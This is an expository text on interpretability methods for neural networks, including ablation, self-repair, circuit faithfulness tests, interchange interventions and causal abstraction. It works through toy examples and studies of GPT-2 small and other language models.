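The newest readouts are in plain English. A natural language autoencoder, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses two modified copies of a language model, one to turn an activation into a few short phrases and the other to turn the phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. With three of the company's Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

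Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pass this test and still be false. They imagine a description that lists words that set the state off, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim could be true, missing or wrong without much effect on the score. In the toy network, "the ink is green" is enough to rebuild h2 exactly, and so is the false description "the ink is green, and the network is using this to judge the digit".

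Anthropic's researchers deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Deleting a true claim made them worse than deleting a false one did, which suggests that the score tracks truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the text also made them worse than deleting an unrelated one did. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that wording can score well by producing an activation close to the right one. All the deleted claims were about the input text, and none was about what the activation does in the model, where a false description would mislead people most.

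A stronger reply is that editing a description can change a model's behaviour. When a model was about to finish a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", computed how this changed the rebuilt activation, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the output, but the evidence came from changing the activations and observing the result, not from the reconstruction score.

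## Evidence from removing and keeping parts of the network

Changing activations can distinguish h1 from h2 in the toy network, which reading them could not do. The crudest change, called ablation, is to remove part of the network and see what happens to its answers. Neuroscientists reason similarly from damage to parts of the brain.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part of a network is necessary for the network's success if success falls when we remove that part, and sufficient if success survives when we remove everything else.

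Setting h2 to zero in the toy network leaves accuracy at 100%. Setting h1 to zero makes the output the sign of zero, so the network can only guess or repeat one answer, and accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy is 100% with only h1 kept and 50% with only h2 kept. So h1 is necessary and sufficient for perfect accuracy, and h2 is neither, which matches the wiring.

The variant with a copy, whose output is the sign of h1 + h3, gives a different result. Setting either h1 or h3 to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries A. Setting both to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Each copy is sufficient but not necessary, so an analyst who removed one unit at a time would find no unit that affects accuracy.

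### What to put in place of a removed part

Removing a part of a network means replacing its activations, because the rest of the computation still needs values there. Zero ablation replaces them with 0. Mean ablation uses their average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the part's activations on a different, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the network the best average performance.

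Two small networks show how much the choice matters. The first is the earlier example, which outputs the sign of 2h1 + h2. The second outputs the sign of h1 + g − 3, where g is a unit that equals 3 on every input.

| Replacement | Accuracy after removing h1 from the first network | Accuracy after removing g from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | 50% |
| Mean | 90% | 100% |
| Value from another input | 50% | 100% |
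| Best constant | 90% | 100% |

Unit g carries no information, but zero ablation makes it look essential because the rest of the second network relies on its being 3. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, avoided zero ablation for this reason when they studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that the method gave noisy results. In the first network, replacing h1 with any constant close to zero lets h2 decide the answer, and h2 is right 90% of the time. Replacing h1 with its value from another input gives the wrong information about A half of the time, and because h1 outvotes h2, accuracy falls to 50%. The 90% measures how well the rest of the network does without h1, while the 50% also includes the harm from false information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) motivates optimal ablation by citing several studies in which the type of ablation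 changed which parts seemed responsible for a behaviour.

Replacements can also push a network into states that it does not normally reach. In the toy network, h1 is always +1 or −1, so setting it to zero gives it a value that no input produces. Resampling uses only normal values but changes how often they occur together, so h1 and h2 would disagree on half of the inputs instead of a tenth. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that training does not prepare models for such states, so their responses may be erratic and easy to misread.

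Their best example involves a routine rescaling step. Just before a language model scores the possible next words, it divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing an attention head (a component that moves information between words) usually makes the total smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining activations less. If *r* is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in score = (*r* − 1) × original score + *r* × change in the head's own contribution.

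Suppose the right word's score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and *r* is 1.02. The new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. The score drops by only 0.21, so more than half of the 0.5 loss comes back although no other part of the network has reacted. Rushing and Nanda measured *r* for one head of a small model, on the 2% of words where that head contributed most. The value exceeded 1 on 91% of these words after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

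### Erasing a direction

Because real networks spread properties over many units, a researcher may want to remove a property instead of a unit. In 2021 Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg called one way of doing this amnesic probing. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property and subtracts from every activation vector *h* its component along the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1:

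*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*.

A new probe may still detect the property in what remains, so the researcher repeats the removal until no linear probe does better than chance, then checks whether the network's behaviour has changed.

Correlated properties make the results of erasure hard to interpret. If we erase B from the toy network, the first probe finds the direction h2, and removing it leaves accuracy at 100%. A second probe can still predict B from h1 on 90% of inputs, because A and B usually agree. Removing h1 as well lowers accuracy to 50%, which would wrongly suggest that the network relies on ink colour. Stopping after one round would have given the right answer in this case, but an analyst who did not know the wiring would have no reason to stop.

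### How GPT-2 small finds an indirect object

Wang and colleagues used ablation to support one of the most detailed explanations of a language model's behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". It gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference in score is 3.56.

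Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" attributes this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer the attention of a final group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy whichever name they attend to. The crucial feature is therefore which name is repeated.

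The feature, a repeated name, determined how they removed parts of the network. They used mean ablation, but took the averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences always repeat a name, so averages over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The feature also predicts when the model should fail. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time.

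To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three they knew of, and the gap between the scores shrank by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and heads that normally lower its score lowered it less. They picked out eight of the heads that had taken over and called them backup name movers.

### Self-repair

The copy in the toy variant does the same thing whether or not h1 is present, but GPT-2's backup heads change what they do when the name movers are removed, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favors networks that still work without them.

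In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole cause. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

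Part of the compensation came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from layers that normally lower the preferred word's score, which lowered it less once it had dropped. *The Hydra Effect* calls this lowering erasure. If an early part adds 1 to a score and a later part subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the early part lowers the final score by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They took the change in the correct word's score and subtracted the change in the removed head's own contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They estimate very roughly that rescaling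 accounts for up to 30% of the repair. They also suspect that many layers improve on a running guess, so a later head may do what the removed head would have done, but they consider their evidence for this preliminary.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds that compensation in an image model depends on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. Its controls disturb the same place by the same amount, but in a way unrelated to the block's computation. Rescaling alone would make the network react the same way to any disturbance of the same size, so it can't fully explain the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that when the name movers in GPT-2 small are removed, two heads account for 39% of the compensation. These heads suppress names the model is already about to predict.

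Backup parts are hard to find by removing one part at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks 141 of GPT-2 small's heads, leaving out the three name movers, by how much their removal matters. The eight known backups come near the bottom, and the ranking separates them from the other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grows once the name movers are removed raises the AUROC to 0.94. This method works only if the main heads are already known.

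### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let *F*(*X*) be the average gap between the two names' scores when only the parts in *X* work normally, *M* the whole model, and *C* the circuit.

A circuit *C* is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model *M*, meaning that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, where *F* measures performance. It is complete if the two also perform about equally after the same parts are removed from both, meaning that |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every set *K* of the circuit's parts. It is minimal if, for each part, there is some set of other parts such that, once they are removed from the circuit, removing that part too clearly changes performance.

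Three candidate circuits for the toy variant with the copy show why a good circuit has to meet all three:

| Candidate circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | no | yes |
| h1 and h3 | yes | yes | yes |
| h1, h2 and h3 | yes | yes | no |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing h1 leaves the circuit at chance but the network at 100%. In the second circuit, removing h1 has no effect while h3 is present, but performance depends entirely on h1 once h3 is gone. Minimality allows a part to count even if it matters only after other parts are removed, so it keeps backup parts that ordinary ablation would rule out.

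The circuit in GPT-2 small had a gap 0.46, or 13%, smaller than the model's 3.56. Removing any one of its 26 heads, after some set of other removals, changed the gap by at least 1% of the model's, though some heads changed it by little more than that. The circuit did worst on completeness. Its heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a search for bad cases found sets whose removal left their gaps 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's full gap.

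They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. It came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit, but removing parts at random easily showed that it was incomplete. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit. Even perfect faithfulness would not single out one circuit, since Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several that exactly reproduced the behaviour of the same tiny network.

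### Testing circuits against chance

A shortfall of 13% is hard to judge without knowing how a random circuit would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests that treat a circuit as a set of connections.

Shi and colleagues' strictest tests check a circuit for three ideal properties. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, the scores of the network left after removing the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's. For minimality, they add random paths to the circuit, remove a connection from each path, and measure the effect. Removing any of the circuit's original connections should have a larger effect than about 90% of these removals.

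The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand and four that they had discovered in trained networks. Of the discovered circuits, one continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, one supplies the next variable name in code documentation, one finds the indirect object of a sentence, and one completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

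| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Code documentation | fail | fail | unclear |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The result is "unclear" because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results count the documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from the useless ones. The circuits that failed the equivalence test failed by a wide margin. The indirect-object circuit beat the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three on 10% or fewer.

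A circuit can pass the equivalence or independence test because the test is too weak to detect a real difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The repeated-sequence circuit passed the independence test with the same measured dependence, 0.001, as two circuits that failed, so it may have passed partly because its test set had only 40 texts.

Less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so chance does not explain their faithfulness. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from outside that circuit. But about half of the later-year circuit's connections, and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

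Oddly, for the same two circuits, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a similar sentence with key words changed, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

### One skill, several mechanisms

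Necessity and sufficiency can change during training even when success doesn't. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how models learn to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They measured the gap *G* between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. They defined a part's necessity as the share of *G* that disappeared when they replaced its activations with averages. To measure sufficiency, they gave the part its activations from the sentence with the other subject, rather than keeping the part and removing the rest, and measured how far this shifted the model towards the verb that fits that subject.

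A model with about a billion parameters had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, with 99% accuracy. At that point two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about grammatical number from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, when accuracy was 95%. An explanation naming the two layer 15 heads would have been right at step 2,000 and mostly wrong later, although accuracy had barely changed.

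At the end of training, a circuit of that one head and 18 neurons accounted for most of the behaviour. Replacing its activations with averages reduced *G* from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit was 78% necessary. It was also 83% sufficient. Yao and colleagues then averaged out a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output. This removed 71% of *G*, about as much as averaging out the whole head, while removing the other 255 dimensions did no harm. The circuit also worked on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

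### When the criteria disagree

A part can be sufficient without being necessary, like either copy in the toy variant. A part can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the right answer depended on whether A and B agree, a network would need both, and neither would be useful alone.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found that necessity and sufficiency did not closely match in large language models, though they altered the models' inputs and not their internal parts. Eight models either matched clients to financial advisers or rated the risk of prompts, and named the three factors that had influenced them most. A factor's necessity score was how often changing it changed the decision, and its sufficiency score was how often keeping it while blanking out the others preserved the decision. Ranking the three factors by each score gave only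 loosely similar orders. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' average agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for advisers and from 0.38 to 0.87 for risk. With three factors and three trials per score, some of the disagreement is probably noise.

Larger changes altered the rating more often here too. Replacing the factor that a model named first changed the model's rating 71% of the time when the replacement was a different kind of risk, but only 31% of the time when it was the same risk reworded.

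More data would not remove all such disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These measures include one based on deleting the named features and one based on keeping only those features. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the review "The food was not good and the service was awful" is negative. Deleting "not" might lower this to 60%, and deleting "awful" might lower it to 80%, so "not" is the better explanation under the first measure. But the model might be 70% sure if only "awful" remains and 50% sure if only "not" remains, so "awful" is the better explanation under the second.

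Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. A list of features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the right meaning depends on the purpose of the explanation. One of their examples is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Their analysis covers input features, but the claim that a feature explains a network's success can also mean either of these things.

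### What a removal can show

If removing a part lowers accuracy, the network's success on those inputs depended on something about the part. This conclusion is more certain if the replacement was a value that might normally occur in the network, and if an unrelated change of the same size did less harm. The drop in accuracy does not show that the part carried information, since setting unit g to zero also lowered accuracy to 50%, even though g is constant. It also does not identify what information the part carried, as the rewired toy network showed.

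If accuracy holds up after a part is removed, the network can do without that part, at least on the inputs tested. The intact network may still use the part, because a copy or backup may have made up for its removal. Accuracy also doesn't reflect effects that leave the answer the same, such as h2's effect on 2h1 + h2. Removing a part can even raise accuracy, as it does in some networks that learn to match brackets.

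When a part of the network is removed, a backup may take over its job. Holding later parts at their original values prevents this and reveals the removed part's contribution. It does not reveal a copy that was already doing the same job. Finding one requires removing both parts at once, and there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name mover heads that Wang and colleagues removed together were one of those triples.

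## Evidence from swapping internal states: causal abstraction

Swapping replaces a part's value with the value it would have on a different input, so unlike removal, it can show what information the part carries. If h1 stands for "the digit is 5 or more", then replacing its value on a picture of a 3 with its value on a picture of an 8 should change the answer in a way we can predict.

### Interchange interventions

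An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations of one part. They then run it on the base, overwriting the same part with the recorded values, and compare the output with the prediction of a proposed algorithm.

The prediction comes from doing the same swap in the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the toy network stores whether A is true in a variable, then answers +1 if the variable is true and −1 if it is false. The hypothesis is that h1 holds this variable. Let the base be a green 3 (A false, B true) and the source a black 8 (A true, B false). When the variable takes its value from the source, the algorithm answers +1. In the network, the swap changes h1 from −1 to +1 and leaves h2 at +1, so the output is +1, as predicted.

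Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If we draw both inputs at random, the claim that h1 holds A scores 100%, because the network always gives the source input's answer. The claim that h2 holds A scores 50%, which is chance level. Swapping h2 changes nothing, so the network still gives the base input's answer while the algorithm gives the source input's, and they agree only when both inputs have the same right answer. On pairs with different right answers, the claim would score 0%.

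The same test gives these scores for the other versions of the toy network:

| Network | Claim | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output is the sign of h1 + h3 (two copies of A) | h1 alone holds A | 75% |
| Output is the sign of h1 + h3 | h1 and h3 together hold A | 100% |
| Output is the sign of h2 (rewired) | h2 holds A | 90% |
| Output is the sign of h2 | h2 holds B, and the network answers by B | 100% |

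Swapping one copy reveals the other, which setting one copy to zero did not. If the base and the source have different answers, the swapped copy and the untouched copy cancel, and the network's output is at chance. Swapping also distinguishes the two interpretations of the rewired network, which removing h2 could not do. The algorithms that use A and B make different predictions when the source's digit and ink disagree, and those sources account for the whole gap between 90% and 100%.

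### Causal abstraction

A proposed algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. An alignment map determines which interventions match by pairing each variable with the part of the network's state that represents it. In the toy example, it pairs the variable with h1. According to Méloux and colleagues, a perfect IIA for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network.

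Real networks rarely score 100%, so researchers measure approximate abstraction. This requires choosing a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a way of averaging the results. IIA is one combination of these choices, so an IIA score always depends on which swaps the experimenter tried. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) summarises the theory, drawing on a longer theoretical paper by Atticus Geiger and other colleagues.

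An algorithm with no internal variables is a causal abstraction of any network that gives the same answers, so we learn nothing about the network's internals by finding one. Swapping too much is also uninformative, because copying the toy network's entire state from the source always produces the source's answer. The claim that "the state holds the answer" therefore scores 100% however the network works.

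### Searching for a direction

In the toy network, A has a unit of its own. Suppose we mix the two units, so that the network's activations are

u1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 and u2 = (h1 − h2)/√2,

and the output is the sign of u1 + u2. This network gives the same answers as before, since u1 + u2 is a multiple of h1. But swapping u1 scores 93% for the claim that it holds A, and swapping u2 scores 53%. Neither unit is the variable. The variable lies along the direction halfway between them, and swapping only the part of the state that lies along that direction scores 100%. For a direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

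new state = base state + ((source state − base state) · *v*) *v*.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions by training a rotation of the activations. The method swaps the first few rotated coordinates and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter chooses how many coordinates to swap, but a later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too.

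The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two things are equal and the other whether one word entails another. On closer inspection, the representation of entailment could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words. So the perfect alignment did not show that the network had stored entailment as a single unit of information.

Pîslar and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They tested algorithms with different intermediate results. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers was the most accurate of the partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes the second number without access to the third. The algorithm that adds all three at once scored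 100% at every layer, even before any addition had happened, because the 256 dimensions being swapped were enough to carry whatever the answer depended on.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search looks for a swap of internal states that gives the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use.

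Their smallest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit tracks the input but isn't connected to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping the first or the second unit alone leaves the output at 1. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first and the second gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output. This swap gives the same output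 as swapping the third unit, although neither the first nor the second unit normally passes the input on to the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of finding the indirect object. The model has to represent whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Swapping in this information from a sentence with the names in the other order should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much the swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores. At a reduction of 100%, the two names score equally on average, and above that the wrong name scores higher.

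They ran distributed alignment search at two places, the feedforward units in layer 8 and the running total to which every layer adds its output. Earlier work on the circuit had found those feedforward units unimportant. Their 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect. For each direction they found, they also tried a swap with the disconnected part removed.

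| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the feedforward units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the running total, all three swaps have about the same effect. In the feedforward units, the effect of swapping the single direction depends largely on a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself, and swapping all the units has no useful effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which the model cannot have learned.

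They think the running total is less prone to the problem because everything the model passes on at that position has to go through it. Information can bypass a feedforward layer.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that a direction can be faithful to the computation and still have a disconnected part, because the activations that inputs produce can also vary along disconnected dimensions.

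They illustrate this with the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues accept the direction of the third unit as faithful. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the direction fails the test.

This depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it, the swap gives the full 5. But the rejected direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the accepted direction. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the two directions exchange roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations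 from different components.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure, because a large reduction in the gap need not change the model's answer. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the gap has shrunk by about half, but the answer is the same. The direction in GPT-2's feedforward units changed 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets over 90% of these sentences right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already answered in their paper that a model often has several components that send the same signal, so a component matters if swapping it reliably removes half of the gap, even if that never changes the answer alone.

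The two groups hardly disagree about the data. In their own run, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the running total after layer 8 and 4% in the feedforward units. No single attention head in layer 8 scored above 0%, although the heads together carried the information. Geiger, who helped write the reply, later co-authored the conference version of the paper it criticised.

Makelov and colleagues are more convincing about random weights, since a method that finds a direction in a layer with random weights would also find one in a trained layer that does nothing. Wu and colleagues are right that an analyst who relied on IIA would have rejected this particular direction. They also fairly criticize a second experiment, which looked for a direction that would make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may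 fit only that pair, and it supports only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer".

### Any algorithm, if the map is free

Both groups used rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction only requires the map to be invertible, so it could be arbitrarily complicated.

Consider an odd algorithm for the toy task: work out whether A and B agree, then answer by B if they do and by the opposite of B if they don't. It always gives the right answer. The toy network computes nothing of the kind, since it simply reads h1. But we can describe the network's state with two new coordinates,

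z1 = h1 × h2 and z2 = h2.

The first, z1, is +1 when A and B agree and −1 when they don't. The original units can be recovered, because h1 = z1 × z2. Now take a base where both properties are true and a source where only A is true. Swapping z1 gives z1 = −1 and z2 = +1, so h1 becomes −1, and so does the output. The algorithm predicts this output and also matches the network on every other pair, so the IIA is 100%. No linear map can do this. The multiplication that compares A with B happens in our map, not in the network.

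Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version. If we place no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Every layer preserves the input, so that two different inputs never lead to the same activations.
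- From every layer, the network can reach every output, meaning that for each possible answer some activations would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition, though it sounds strong, almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third condition can fail in theory for some language models, but apparently it rarely does in practice.

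The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because different inputs give different activations, each activation pattern uniquely identifies its input. A single real number can encode the whole pattern, so the map can store that encoding in every new coordinate. Each coordinate, including the one that stands for the algorithm's variable, then contains enough information to determine the variable's value.

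A swap now produces a mixture in which one coordinate carries the source's label and the others carry the base's. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can send it to any state that the network does not otherwise use. That state can always be chosen so that the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are uncountably many such states and only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies only distinct labels and the ability to produce each answer.

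### Alignments with untrained networks

Such a map might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their first task was hierarchical equality. The input is four short lists of numbers, and the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. With linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both comparisons fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in earlier work. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop with linear maps does not by itself show that the comparisons are gone from the third layer.

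They then applied the non-linear maps to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The best maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

The second task was finding the indirect object, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, even though those models never learn the task.

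The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the maps that worked became simpler as training went on:

| Alignment map | IIA on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before any training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
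| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and approaches perfect at the end |

These results have limits. An algorithm that copies the first list scored about 50% on the equality task with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since the information seemed to be present. When they tested the indirect-object maps on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low, apparently because the maps had fitted the particular names used in training. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs.

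So training on one set of names and testing on another would have exposed these maps. Wu and colleagues had asked for this precaution in their reply. They claim only that an IIA of 100% means the algorithm faithfully describes the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. A random network with a perfect score on the names used in training is consistent with that claim, but few people would say it implements the algorithm.

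### Linear maps and parasite features

The most obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The table gives some support for this, since the linear map's score rose as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and they would miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly.

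In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can be misleading too. The toy network is enough to see how. Describe its state by h2 and by the difference h1 − h2. This is a linear map, and we can reverse it. If we swap h2 while holding the difference fixed, h1 has to move as well:

new h1 = base h1 − base h2 + source h2.

When the two inputs have different ink, the swap changes h1 by 2, which is enough to make the output follow the source's ink. The false claim that the network answers by ink colour therefore scores 95%, even though h2 has no path to the output. It loses the other 5% on pairs with the same ink, where the swap does nothing and the base's digit and ink may disagree. If digit and ink matched in every test image, the claim would score 100%.

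Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs by one property to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever both directions exist and the inputs form clusters that are tight and far enough apart. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

One experiment tested the rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English should follow this rule. The map was a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear step on only two coordinates. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, swaps through this map strongly controlled the verb, so gender seemed to determine number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

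The second case is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would propose the rule in the first. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, swapping this variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it.

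Two checks suggested that this was a parasite as well. In the plane that the map had found, one direction separated the sums with a carry from those without, and the perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For subject-verb agreement, which the model certainly does, the two directions lined up. When Sutter and colleagues removed the whole plane from the model's activations, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore barely needed the plane to add, even though the swap could control the answer.

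Self-repair might explain the small drop, as they acknowledge, and the carry might still exist in some non-linear form. But the case combines two kinds of evidence well, since high IIA shows that changing a feature can control the output, and removing the feature tests whether the network relied on it.

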